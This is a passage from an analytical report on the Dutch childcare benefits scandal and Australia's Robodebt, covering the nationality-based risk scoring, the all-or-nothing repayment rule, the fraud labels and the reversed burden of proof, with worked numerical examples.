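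Staff then searched their databases for the people connected with the tip, who could include all the parents at an agency. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that these searches covered income, family relationships, benefit payments, bank accounts and up to two nationalities per person. From 2014 staff summarised the results in a "quick scan", which could include a table of the group's nationalities. They discussed it at a fortnightly meeting and decided what to do next. An employee told the regulator that staff had no fixed policy for these decisions and relied mainly on experience.

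The tax administration defended its use of nationality as a way to see how "homogeneous" a group was. In its experience, shared family ties, neighbourhood or nationality could be a sign of organised abuse. These ties are weak evidence of abuse among an agency's clients, because parents often find a childminder through friends and relatives. An honest agency may therefore also have clients who live near each other and speak the same language. The regulator found nothing in the searches or quick scans to support the claim that nationality helped to detect fraud.

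The best-known case, CAF-11, concerned Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the Benefits Office stopped payments to parents who used the agency, without first establishing that each of them had done something wrong. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report and the advisory committee's later finding of institutional bias both concerned this case.

In 2016, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax office was recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet, according to the tax news site Nextens, which cited RTL Nieuws and Trouw. At a nursery in Almere, the office had stopped benefits for half the parents, and almost all of those parents were of foreign origin. This pattern is troubling, but it does not prove that officials chose those parents because of their origin.

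In 2020 Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen, the unit responsible for compensation, reviewed other investigations to see which resembled CAF-11. Its *Aanvullende Analyse CAF/Fraudezaken* (2020) covers the investigation of the agency and then the decisions about the parents. The distinction matters because investigators can have good reason to inspect an agency but not to suspect a particular parent. If a childminder invents hours for some children, the parents of the others may have paid correct bills and know nothing about it.

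Twice in early 2014, the Benefits Office searched for everyone of a single nationality who had applied for benefits in a given period. In a case it called Arena, the tax administration had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people. Someone had filed the returns from an IP address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, the Benefits Office requested data on every Ghanaian national who had applied for an allowance since January 2013, 6,047 of whom had applied for childcare benefit. The regulator could not work out why such a limited tip had led to such a broad search. Staff found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

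In the other case, Beilen, investigators noticed that two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud were active again. The office requested data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013. An evaluation report labelled 246 applicants as risky, and the office decided to send them letters about a visit to its counter. The office did not need the risk model to extend its suspicion from two numbers to hundreds of people.

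### The FSV register

FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*) was a database in which staff across the tax administration recorded tips and suspicions of fraud. It listed about 270,000 people when the administration shut it down in February 2020. Staff did not need proof to add someone, and people did not know they were on it. A listing could lead to closer checks or make it harder to get help with debts.

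The risk model produced a new score every month, but a name could stay in the FSV register for years after the original suspicion was out of date. The register covered taxes as well as benefits, so we cannot tell from its size how many childcare parents it harmed. A parent could also be added after a CAF investigation had begun, in which case FSV made her position worse but was not the reason officials had picked her.

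### What the regulator could establish

The data protection authority began its inquiry after a tip in April 2017 about second nationalities in spreadsheets. That July, the tax administration told the authority that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the Benefits Office admitted that this answer had been partly wrong or incomplete. By then, some relevant material no longer existed, which limited what the authority could prove.

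| Use of nationality | What the regulator documented | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Stored second nationalities | 1.4 million people with two nationalities in the payment system in May 2018 | How many were Dutch applicants for childcare benefit |
| Indicator in the risk model | Use from March 2016 to October 2018 | Use before March 2016, although the tax administration said it began in 2013 |
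| Monthly counts of applicants by nationality | A request from July 2013 and one surviving result | Whether staff ran the search every month, since an employee had deleted the results |
| Fraud searches | 213 searches between May 2018 and February 2019, all including nationality | How many different parents they covered |
| Search for Ghanaian applicants | Data on 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit | Whether the office had really taken no further action against them, as it claimed |

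The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that the tax office had broken data protection law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and by using nationality in the risk model and to look for organised fraud. It found that both uses of nationality were also discriminatory.

On the risk model, the regulator argued that a foreign parent with a valid residence permit, or an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, can be just as entitled to the benefit as a Dutch parent. The office could have based an indicator on these conditions, which would have been more relevant to entitlement. Instead, it raised the risk score of everyone without Dutch nationality and could not justify the difference in treatment.

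The regulator did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. It could not show that the office had meant to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or should have foreseen that using nationality would have this effect.

The government accepted the findings and left any penalty to the regulator, as Van Huffelen reminded parliament in a further *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The regulator's decision of 25 November (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) imposed a fine of €2.75 million. In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax administration another €3.7 million over FSV. Neither fine concerned the all-or-nothing rule.

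### Amnesty's charge of racial profiling

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) went further than the regulator and concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling. Amnesty relied on the regulator's report, parliamentary papers and the government's answers to its questions. It documented that the model used Dutch citizenship as a risk factor and that officials could not see the reasons for a score. From this it inferred that the designers associated certain nationalities with fraud and that the tax administration saw a link between ethnicity and crime.

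A month later, Van Huffelen's letter gave this inference some support. She confirmed that the Bulgarian fraud was one reason for the indicator, so the office had let a crime by one group count against all applicants without Dutch nationality. Her other reason was that foreign applicants made more mistakes. The office could have believed this without thinking they were dishonest, but it is still a poor basis for treating people differently.

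The model did not use second nationality, so a Dutch citizen of Turkish or Moroccan descent got the same points for nationality as any other Dutch citizen. This makes the charge harder to sustain for this one indicator. If such a citizen came under suspicion because of her background, other indicators or the people running an investigation are more likely explanations. The CAF searches look worse in this respect, since staff could request people's second nationality.

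Amnesty also wrote that parents selected by the model "had their benefits suspended". This was broadly true for new applicants while they waited, but people already on benefit kept their old payments, if Van Huffelen's description is right. Despite its report's title, Amnesty called the model a "small but important" part of the affair and did not attribute all the harm to discrimination.

### Did an algorithm cause the scandal?

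Neither the regulator's report nor Van Huffelen's letter shows how many of the affected parents came through each route. If staff checked exactly 100 applications a month while the model was in use, they carried out about 8,000 checks, some of them on the same people. The office also described the cut-off in other ways, which could mean a very different number. The Ombudsman gives a figure of 232 families for CAF-11, but that covers a single case.

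The ministry later counted the model's selections and their outcomes in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Even a complete count could not show how much of the scandal was due to the model, because some parents may have had a high score and also used an agency under investigation, and others may have passed the check and suffered only a delay.

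There is still a serious case that the model played a central role. Any check was dangerous under the all-or-nothing rule, and the model helped to decide who was checked for more than six years. Van Huffelen acknowledged that the groups with the highest scores were also clearly visible among the parents seeking redress. We would expect this if the model had steered officials towards the people least able to cope with a large debt. It isn't proof, because the same people received the largest benefits and would have had more to lose under any method of selection.

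The tax office also used the scores outside the monthly checks. It told the regulator that CAF staff used them only to add information to existing tips, not to select cases. But *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), a review by the accountancy firm PwC for the ministry, later found three quick scans in which the scores had helped determine whether the office opened a CAF case. The office also reused data prepared for the model in another selection, which targeted high benefits with a high risk. The model therefore had more influence than its official purpose suggests, although three quick scans are not enough to show that it was the main reason for the CAF investigations.

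The Benefits Office was already stopping payments to whole groups of parents before the model existed, which is the simplest argument against blaming the model. Even after April 2013, the model was not used to select cases for the final settlement. CAF investigations normally began with a tip about an agency, and officials could then suspect all of its clients without a model score for any of them.

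If the office had drawn the same number of applications by lottery instead of using the model, reviewers would still have demanded the same documents and applied the same all-or-nothing rule. They might have found fewer errors, and fewer of the families in trouble would have been poor or foreign, but parents who could not document their payments would still have faced ruinous debts. If the office had kept the model but reclaimed only the amounts that parents could not justify, a biased selection would still have been unfair, but far fewer parents would have lost a year's benefit over a small error.

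The model therefore probably had more influence on which parents were harmed than on how badly. It was still a cause of the harm to parents whom the office would not otherwise have checked. Parents it selected partly because they weren't Dutch had a legitimate complaint even if the reviewer found nothing wrong and the only consequence was a late payment.

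## Why could a small shortfall cost a Dutch parent the whole benefit?

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the Benefits Office required parents to pay their full childcare bill to qualify for any benefit. The office derived this rule from two acts read together, as no single article of Dutch law stated it. Lawyers have disagreed about how far the acts supported it.

### How the entitlement became zero

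The childcare act (*Wet kinderopvang*) entitles parents to a benefit towards the childcare costs they have to pay. Under article 1.7, the amount depends on their means and on those costs. The act does not clearly provide for a parent who pays only part of the bill. The Awir, the general law on allowances, adds a duty to give the office information (article 18). Under article 26 of the Awir, if revising a benefit leaves an amount to recover, "the person concerned shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". This translation comes from the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), which the Dutch parliament requested from the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body of constitutional law experts.

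In applying these provisions, the office first revised a parent's entitlement for the year to zero if she could not show full payment. Because her entitlement was now zero, it then demanded that she repay all the advances she had received.

A parent could lose the whole benefit for leaving part of her own contribution unpaid, for paying it but not keeping the bank statements, or for having no proof of the hours of care. Amnesty International also lists late payments and a missing signature on the childcare contract. According to the Venice Commission, it made no difference whether the parent had acted in good faith.

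One couple received €15,937 in 2014 and the same amount in 2015. They could not account for €2,174.30 in the first year and €8,016 in the second, but under the all-or-nothing rule they owed the full €15,937 for each year. Bart Jan van Ettekoven (2021) gives these figures in *Tussen wet en recht*, from one of the October 2019 cases in which the Council of State abandoned the rule. He headed the Council's judicial division and was defending its record, and he points out that the gaps were not trivial.

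### What a missing €500 cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of childcare costs €12,000. The parent receives €10,000 in benefit and has to contribute €2,000 herself. She can show that she paid the provider €11,500. If *C* is the cost, *B* the benefit and *p* the amount she can show she paid, the two ways of calculating her repayment are:

$$R_{\text{all-or-nothing}}=B \quad\text{if } p<C,\qquad\qquad R_{\text{scaled}}=B\left(1-\frac{p}{C}\right)$$

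Under the all-or-nothing rule, she repays €10,000. If the office instead scales the benefit to the costs she paid, she was entitled to €10,000 × 11,500 ÷ 12,000 = €9,583.33 and repays €416.67. The all-or-nothing rule makes her debt 24 times as large. It leaves her paying €11,500 for childcare that should have cost her €2,000, and she still owes the provider the missing €500 if it really is unpaid.

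Each missing euro costs her about 83 cents under the scaled formula, but under the all-or-nothing rule she owes €10,000 whatever the size of the gap. She would owe the same amount if she had paid the provider nothing and spent the benefit on something else.

The government adopted the scaled method after the Council of State's reversal. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019) gives the example of a parent with a €10,000 bill and €9,000 in benefit who pays only €9,500 and has to repay €450. Payments still normally count only if the parent makes them before 1 March of the following year, or under a written payment arrangement agreed by then, and being short of money is not an excuse. But a parent who misses the deadline now loses only the benefit on the late part of the bill.

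The strict rule had a purpose. Van Ettekoven describes how some childminding agencies tampered with their accounts and with parents' contributions. An agency could, for example, bill €12,000 and quietly waive the parent's €2,000, so that the state paid the entire real price. Scaling the benefit to what the parent paid already corrects for this. She has paid €10,000 of a €12,000 bill, so her entitlement falls to €8,333 and she repays €1,667. That is one-sixth of the real price, the same share she was supposed to contribute. Scaling doesn't punish her for taking part, but the office could impose fines for that.

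### Did the law require this?

The tax administration had an alternative from early on. In 2009 it asked the State Advocate, the government's outside lawyer, how to handle fraudulent arrangements at childminding agencies. He advised setting a lower benefit for parents who had not paid their contribution and then assessing each case individually. He thought it arguable that the tax administration could provisionally set the benefit at zero, as long as parents got the chance to show that they had childcare costs. The tax administration instead adopted the strict reading, and the Council of State upheld it from 2011. The Venice Commission concluded that the law had not required this reading.

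Van Ettekoven accepts that his court could have read the childcare act differently in 2011. But he maintains that article 26 of the Awir left no room for interpretation, because parliament had deliberately written that people must repay the amount "in its entirety".

In *De Afdeling Bestuursrechtspraak en de rechtsstatelijke crisis van de Toeslagenaffaire*, the constitutional lawyer Leonard Besselink (2021) replies that article 26 obliges people to pay everything the office reclaims, but does not determine how much it may reclaim. The government's explanatory memorandum to the Awir describes the amount to repay as the overpaid part. He also points out that the housing benefit act specifies when a tenant is entitled to nothing, while the childcare act has no such provision. He argues that the state cannot impose so heavy a burden without a basis in statute.

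Besselink's argument is more convincing for a parent like the one in the example. If her entitlement is €9,583.33, the "entire amount of the recovery" is €416.67, so article 26 does her no harm even on the most literal reading. Article 26 is an obstacle only if the office wants to forgive part of a genuine overpayment, for instance because an agency had deceived the parent. Scaling the benefit required a different reading of the childcare act, not that kind of leniency. Van Ettekoven accepts that this reading was possible, and the district court in Rotterdam was already using it in 2013 and 2014.

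### Stopped payments and earlier years

The office often stopped paying while it investigated, as it did with the parents in the CAF-11 case, where it ultimately found no fraud. The parliamentary committee found that stopping the benefit of whole groups in that case had been unlawful. The Venice Commission, drawing on the committee's report, says this group approach assumed that 80% of the recipients were "bad" and 20% were "good". Even if that estimate had been right, one in five of the parents whose benefit was stopped would have been innocent.

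Stopping the benefit could also cause the shortfall that the rule penalised. The parent in the example pays €1,000 a month for childcare, of which €833 comes from the state. If the office stops the benefit at the end of August, she has to find the full €1,000 herself each month for the rest of the year. Suppose she borrows most of it and ends the year €500 short. She has received €6,667 in benefit and paid €11,500 for childcare. If the benefit were scaled in proportion to what she paid, she would be entitled to €9,583, and the office would owe her another €2,917. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay all €6,667, which was her benefit for the eight months before the investigation started.

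The office could then look at earlier years. The law originally set no limit on how far back it could go, but in 2016 the Council of State capped the period at five years. A parent who made the same mistake every year, such as paying part of the bill in cash, could lose the benefit for all of those years. If the parent in the example had a €500 gap in each of five years, she would owe €50,000, compared with €2,083 under scaling. These figures are invented, and they are low for some families. The Venice Commission mentions parents who had received around €30,000 a year and had to repay several years of benefit.

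### The label "intent or gross negligence"

A parent who could not pay such a debt could ask for a personal payment plan. The tax administration worked out what she could afford each month and collected that amount for 24 months. It did not actively pursue the rest, although for another three years it could deduct it from one-off tax refunds and back payments of benefit. The alternative was a standard plan, under which she repaid the full debt in at most 24 equal instalments.

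If the administration attributed the debt to "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*), only the standard plan was available. Suppose the parent who owes €10,000 can afford €50 a month. On a personal plan, she pays €1,200 over two years, and the administration stops pursuing the other €8,800. On the standard plan, she has to pay €416.67 a month, which is as much as she would have owed in total if the office had reduced her benefit in proportion to the shortfall.

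A parent could be labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence without having committed fraud. According to Auditdienst Rijk's *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), an investigation by the central government's audit service, intent meant knowingly doing something wrong or knowingly accepting a considerable chance of it. Gross negligence covered serious carelessness by someone who should reasonably have understood that she might receive too much.

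Staff looked into this when a parent asked for a personal plan, so it was her request for help that prompted them to consider whether she was to blame. They did not assess everyone. If the debt was below a certain amount, they were supposed to grant the plan, and if it was above that amount, they assessed her conduct. The tax administration later reconstructed the thresholds for childcare debts, and the auditors examined the evidence for its account:

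| Period | Threshold | What happened above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 4 February 2016 | €1,500 per debt | Staff assessed the parent's conduct |
| 5 to 9 February 2016 | €5,000 a year or €20,000 in total | Staff assessed the parent's conduct |
| 10 to 22 February 2016 | €3,000 a year | Staff applied the label without an assessment |
| 23 February 2016 to 7 November 2019 | €10,000 a year | Staff assessed the parent's conduct |

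There is little documentation for the years before 2016, and the auditors also found labels on debts below €1,500. From April 2018, staff could also extend the label from a debt above €10,000 to a parent's smaller childcare debts from other years, even if those had a different cause. On 8 November 2019, the administration stopped assessing new requests, except in cases involving criminal proceedings or a final fine for a serious offence.

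The thresholds existed to keep the workload manageable. Auditdienst Rijk found no evidence that anyone had checked whether they complied with the law. Many of the assessors were new or temporary staff who knew little about debt collection.

In February 2016 the national collection centre had a backlog of about 7,000 requests. *Versnellingsmaatregelen TG-304* (2016), an internal memo of the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, set out how to clear it in six weeks. Staff would no longer find out why a parent owed the money. If her childcare debt for a year was over €3,000, they would apply the label unless she had used one of two agencies whose clients were exempt. Every letter would contain the same paragraph, blaming the debt on gross carelessness and on the parent's failure to report changes in time. The tax administration expected more objections as a result, so it chose milder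 wording.

The same memo proposed writing to parents who did not have the label and had a gross income under €20,000 to tell them that the administration would not pursue the debt. Under this plan, a mother earning €19,000 would pay nothing if she owed €2,900, but €129 a month for two years if she owed €3,100.

About 990 people received the label during those two weeks, and staff recorded no substantive reason for about 920 of them. This is the clearest example of the size of a debt being treated as proof of fault. The Venice Commission, again citing the parliamentary committee, puts the number of people labelled between 2012 and 2019 at 25,000 to 35,000, and 94% of the labels were unjustified. The two weeks account for only 3% or 4% of those people, so most of the unjustified labels came from periods when staff were supposed to assess each case. The 94% includes cases in which staff had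 failed to record a reason or tell the parent what it was, so it does not show that all those parents had been careful.

A large debt could also keep a parent from settling it through debt counselling. From March 2015 the collection centre used a program that sent counsellors an overview of what their client owed. If the debt exceeded €3,000, or €10,000 from June that year, the program added a statement that the person had acted culpably or in bad faith and that the administration would not cooperate with a settlement. The counsellor could ask for a review. In July 2018 the policy changed so that blame could no longer be the main consideration, but nobody updated the program.

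### From a mistaken check to years of income

The all-or-nothing rule could make a debt large enough to meet the thresholds for an assessment. A €10,000 debt met every threshold used before 23 February 2016, and from then on a debt had to exceed €10,000. A debt scaled to the shortfall would have been €417, below all of the thresholds. Parents with large benefits ended up with large debts, and staff then took the size of the debt as a reason to suspect them.

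Selection made this more likely because staff asked for more documents. Auditdienst Rijk found that a marker such as "CAF" on a parent's file had led staff to ask some people for more evidence than usual, and each extra document was another chance to find a gap. In the auditors' sample, these markers did not in themselves lead staff to refuse payment plans. For most parents, selection therefore probably led to the label by increasing the size of the debt. For some parents, the link was more direct. Those at a childcare agency called Twins had a note on their files with instructions to refuse a personal plan and assess them for intent, because the office believed that most of the cases there involved false documents.

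Suppose a misleading risk score leads the office to check the parent in the example, who has a €500 gap in each of three years. If the office reduces her benefit in proportion to the gaps, she spends some evenings looking for bank statements and repays €1,250. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owes €30,000. If she also gets the label, she has to pay €1,250 every month for two years. For a family earning €20,000 a year before tax, that is three-quarters of its income. A parent with the same gaps whom the office never checked would keep the €30,000.

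## How did citizens come to carry the burden of proof?

Under Australian law, officials could claim a debt only if they had material showing that the government had overpaid someone, whereas Dutch parents had to show from the start that they were entitled to childcare benefit. In practice, people in both countries had to find old records or repay money they had already spent.

### What an Australian debt had to rest on

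Under the Social Security Act 1991, a benefit payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one. Section 1223, the relevant provision, creates a debt when someone has received a payment they were not entitled to. No provision creates a debt merely because the ATO's figures differ from Centrelink's or because a recipient has not answered a letter.

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, Terry Carney argued in *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018). Carney, an emeritus professor at Sydney Law School, had been a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed welfare decisions. He reasoned that Centrelink had to show a difference between what it had paid a person and what they were entitled to, which depended on their earnings in each fortnight. Dividing annual earnings by 26 cannot show what someone earned in a given fortnight, he wrote, just as dividing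 annual rainfall by 26 cannot show how much rain fell in one. He made an exception for people who had held a single job at constant pay.

He then relied on *McDonald*, a 1984 decision of the Full Federal Court. On his reading, there was no debt unless Centrelink produced enough material to support it. In an article for Austaxpolicy, he called this requirement a "practical onus". An official deciding whether someone owes money is not a party to a trial, so the burden here means that she cannot conclude that a debt exists without evidence, and a recipient's silence is not evidence.

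Carney added that an allegation of debt is serious. Under *Briginshaw*, a 1938 High Court decision, serious allegations need better support than "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". His argument doesn't depend on every small overpayment being that serious, which is open to dispute. If an average is no evidence of what someone earned in a fortnight, it fails under any standard of proof.

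A Senate committee recommended that Centrelink resume responsibility for obtaining the information it needed to calculate debts. Carney replied in *The New Digital Future for Welfare* that Centrelink had always had this responsibility by law.

Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), filed for Deanna Amato in her court challenge, makes two further arguments. The first is that Parliament had given DHS powers to obtain exact pay records, which suggests that it did not mean DHS to rely on speculation. The second is that the Act let officials spread income over longer periods for specific purposes, none of which applied to Amato. The government conceded the case before a judge could rule on Amato's arguments.

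### The reasoning in Amato

On 27 November 2019, Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders in Amato's case with the consent of both sides. The court attached a short statement of reasons, which the parties had supplied in a joint letter. Amato's lawyers, Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), summarise the statement in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*.

DHS had assumed that Amato earned her annual income in equal fortnightly amounts. There was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support this, according to the order quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. The different amounts Amato had declared at the time were evidence against it. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore irrational, because the decision-maker had nothing that could support it.

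A consent order carries less weight than a judgment after a contested hearing. The government conceded that the averaging, the 10% penalty and the seizure of Amato's tax refund were unlawful, but the orders did not separately decide her lawyers' argument about the reversed burden of proof. Still, the reversal seems hard to reconcile with the orders' reasoning, because Amato had not answered DHS's letters or calls before it raised the debt, and her silence did not count as material that could support either the debt or the penalty.

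In 2021 the court made a more general declaration when it approved the settlement of a class action. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), it declared that a debt decision was invalid if the government relied solely on averaged ATO data and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant income. Averaging could still be valid when, for example, a contract showed that someone's wages were steady. Justice Murphy also wrote that the government should have made sure it had a proper legal basis before it demanded money, because it had far more information and resources than the recipients.

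### What Dutch parents had to prove

Dutch law openly placed the burden on the parent. The Council of State held that anyone who received childcare benefit had to be able to show that she had childcare costs and how much they were. It based this on the childcare act and the duty to provide information in article 18 of the Awir. A parent typically needed a written contract with the provider, an annual statement or invoices, and bank statements showing what she had paid.

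Someone who asks the state for money normally has to prove her claim, and she usually has the documents. But Dutch parents received the benefit as a provisional advance. When the Benefits Office reviewed it a year or more later, the parent still had to prove her claim, although she had already spent the money on childcare. The office did not have to prove that it had overpaid her. An Australian recipient was better protected on paper, because once Centrelink had paid her for a fortnight, the Act required a reason to turn that payment into a debt.

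The Benefits Office also had duties. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires an authority to gather the relevant facts before it decides and, if the citizen goes to court, to hand over the documents that relate to the case. Even a parent who carried the burden of proof could therefore reasonably expect the office to tell her what it needed and to keep what she sent.

### Eight letters to an old address

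Amato's case shows how the burden worked in practice. Both sides agreed on the facts, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) sets them out almost to the minute.

In June 2012 DHS paid Amato $2,882.20 in Austudy for six fortnights, based on the earnings she had reported from a café job. She stopped receiving benefits in July 2014 and moved house that October. She did not tell DHS and had no duty to, because she was no longer receiving a payment.

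In September 2017, more than five years after the fortnights in question, DHS sent a registered letter to her old address, asking about her 2011–12 income. Australia Post reported delivering the letter. A second registered letter came back in October, and DHS sent a third letter by ordinary post.

A compliance officer phoned on the morning of 27 February 2018 and again at 10.49 am the next day, leaving a message each time. At 11.42 am that day, the officer decided to use the averaged income. The resulting debt was $2,924.28, which was $42.08 more than DHS had paid her for the period, because the calculation included a fortnight for which she had received nothing. With the penalty, DHS demanded $3,215.38.

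The officer had Amato's own figures for each fortnight on file. But under DHS instructions, officers could not use previously reported income unless they could verify it in a conversation with the person. When Amato didn't pick up the phone, DHS therefore set aside the only figures it had for the fortnights that mattered. If the calls failed, officers had to treat the averaged calculation as accurate enough to conclude that the person owed a debt.

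DHS sent five more letters to Amato's old address, eight in all, and in September 2018 took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. She updated her address online ten days later, but DHS did not resend anything. She learned of the debt in January 2019, when her accountant told her the refund was gone.

After Amato phoned DHS in February, an officer removed the extra fortnight but kept the averaging, which left her with a debt of $2,504.42 plus a penalty. Browne and Brumby-Rendell describe this as a common experience. DHS often told people who challenged a debt that it would not reconsider it until they provided payslips or bank statements. Many who did get a formal internal review found that the reviewer had also used averaging.

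### The employer inquiries that DHS dropped

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who could not get pay details from a recipient would ask her employer or bank for them. Carney says that 7% of data-matching discrepancies led to a debt, and only after Centrelink had verified the person's exact fortnightly earnings. DHS investigated only about the same share of discrepancies.

DHS kept its legal power to demand these records but stopped using it routinely, which the Royal Commission considered one of the main changes (excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). Officers had previously used the power to find out whether a debt existed, but under Robodebt, recipients had to contradict the ATO's figure themselves. In its 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes DHS as inviting recipients to "rebut the inference" that they had under-reported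 their income.

The records were not necessarily hard for DHS to get. On 9 July 2019, a month after Amato went to court, DHS used its power to write to the café and the Commonwealth Bank. The café replied within a week and the bank within two. On 21 August DHS recalculated the debt from these records. It found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight, which it waived, and underpaid her by a total of $486.64 in two others.

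Amato said afterwards, "Centrelink will make you jump through hoops to prove your innocence" (The New Daily, *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case*, 2019).

Her case suited such an inquiry because she had only one employer in the relevant year and it was still in business. Carney wrote that some debts went back to 2010 and that many employers had since closed or would not cooperate. DHS would have struggled with some of these cases too, but an employer who ignores a former waitress asking for old payslips is more likely to answer a department that can legally require a reply.

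### Evidence requests in the CAF-11 case

The best-documented Dutch case of such demands is CAF-11, the investigation of parents at the Dadim childminding agency. The Benefits Office stopped their payments and then asked them for evidence. According to the National Ombudsman's 2017 report, the office told parents who sent in their documents that these were insufficient, but not what was missing. Without that information, a parent cannot tell whether she needs another bank statement, a signature on the contract or a better record of the hours.

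The government advisory committee that later found institutional bias in CAF-11 described broad requests for documents, sometimes covering several years, followed by a search for any shortcoming. Even a careful parent could fail such a test. Suppose, using invented figures, that the office wants a contract, an annual statement, 12 invoices and 12 bank statements for each year, and that a parent has a 98% chance of finding any given document. If the chances are independent, the probability that her file is complete for one year is:

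$$0.98^{26}\approx 0.59$$

For three years and 78 documents, the chance of having every one falls to about 21%. Documents tend to go missing together, for instance when a parent changes banks, so the real chance may be higher. But a demand for every document penalises people for ordinary gaps in their records, and the all-or-nothing rule made a gap in the proof of payment very expensive.

Parents also had trouble seeing the evidence the office held on them. In December 2019 some of those involved in CAF-11 finally received their files, with many pages blacked out. The parliamentary committee found that the office had not given the courts complete files either. Even a parent who had kept everything had difficulty contesting a decision, because she could not check whether the office had lost or misread a document she had sent.

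### Why silence is weak evidence

Both systems treated missing evidence as a sign that someone had been overpaid. This makes sense only if people who were overpaid are much more likely than others to leave a letter unanswered.

Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 owe money and 700 do not. In each group, 40% do not reply. The agency hears nothing from 120 people who owe money and 280 who don't. If it treats silence as proof of debt, it creates 400 debts, of which 280 are false.

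Of the silent people, 30% owe money, which is the same as the share among everyone flagged. The agency has therefore learned nothing from their silence. More generally, if a share *a* of the people who owe money and a share *b* of those who don't fail to reply, the probability that a silent person owes money is:

$$P(\text{owes}\mid\text{silent})=\frac{0.3a}{0.3a+0.7b}$$

A silent person is more likely than not to be in debt only if people who owe money are more than 7/3 times as likely to stay silent as people who owe nothing. If 20% of those who owe nothing stay silent, more than 46.7% of those who owe money would have to do the same. For the agency to be right nine times out of ten, people who owe money would have to be 21 times as likely to stay silent.

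In DHS's 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not reply. If 600 of the 1,000 people in the example had not replied, at most 300 of those 600 could have owed money, so at least half of the resulting debts would have been false. The Royal Commission called the pilot results "alarming". If DHS got the same results at full scale, it could expect 60% of its planned interventions to produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averaging.

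A recipient might not have replied because the letter went to an old address, as Amato's did, or because she was ill or could not find her payslips. Carney thought many people who had done nothing wrong assumed Centrelink must be right and paid. A court can sometimes draw an inference against someone who alone knows the facts and refuses to reveal them, but this is fair only if she has received the question and could answer it. In Australia, employers and banks also knew the facts.

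A person's silence also gives no evidence of how much they owe. An official who inferred a debt from Amato's silence would have been right, since she did owe money for one fortnight, but the debt was only $1.48.

### Was it the recipient's job to get it right?

The Australian government argued in its defence that recipients had a duty to report their income correctly and that DHS gave them a chance to correct the record. When the Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, officials answered that averaging was the best available evidence and that DHS used it only if the customer had not taken the opportunity to provide information.

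Part of this defence is sound. Recipients had a duty to report, some did not, and asking them first was sensible because they often knew most about their own work. The class action supports this to some extent. About 202,000 of its 648,000 members had debts that were not based on averaging, and DHS had assessed most of these debts from payslips, bank statements and other information the recipients provided. Murphy thought these members' claims would probably fail.

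However, a duty to report income does not show that a particular person broke it. Amato reported her earnings for all the fortnights in question, on two occasions in June 2012, and DHS used those figures to pay her. A duty to report also does not require people to keep payslips for years in case the government changes its methods. The Royal Commission pointed out that when recipients declared their income, nobody had given them reason to expect they would have to prove it up to five years later.

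Calling the average the "best available evidence" was wrong in a case like Amato's, because her own figures for each fortnight were on file and the café's records were available on request. When a recipient's reports did not match the ATO's total, DHS could have reason to doubt them, but that was a reason to ask for the employer's records, since the average only restated the total that had prompted the inquiry.

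The government's difficulty was cost, because the Department of Human Services did not have the staff to ask employers about several hundred thousand people. It could have pursued fewer cases or dropped those in which it found no evidence. Either would have reduced the savings, but a shortage of staff did not entitle it to raise debts without proof.

Within days of the concession in Amato, Carney (2019) warned in *Robo-debt should be legally dead* that the government was suggesting recipients might still have to prove that Centrelink had not overpaid them.

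The Dutch government had a stronger legal case, since parents had applied for the benefit and the law required them to support their claims. Some agencies also produced false paperwork, so the office had reason to look beyond an annual statement. But parents can meet a burden of proof only if they know what they have to prove. In CAF-11, the office could have sent each parent a list of the missing documents and a deadline. Parents who had not paid still could not have produced the receipts, but the others would have known what to look for.

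## When did the automated result become the decision?

In Australia, the automated result became the decision in July 2015, more than a year before DHS rolled out the online system in full. From then on, staff who worked through the discrepancies by hand applied averaged income to people who did not reply, without first looking for better evidence. The later software did the same. In the Netherlands, officials still decided on each parent's benefit, but the risk model had often selected which files they reviewed, and nobody told them why those files had been selected.

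### Averaging before Robodebt

Australian welfare agencies had been averaging incomes for more than 30 years when DHS designed Robodebt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the practice arose because a recipient's annual income might suggest that she had declared too little, but even a full investigation might not reveal how much of it she had earned while on benefit. The officer could then spread the annual figure over the year. Officials recognised that this could disadvantage some people and that such cases needed particular care.

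Tenille Collins, who worked in compliance at DHS, told the Royal Commission that staff had also used averaging in her previous role, but had checked more with employers before sending notices about possible debts (The New Daily, *Robodebt rushed royal commission hears*, 2023). An officer who checked might learn that a job had ended in December, or that an employer had reported the wrong dates, and close the case without a debt.

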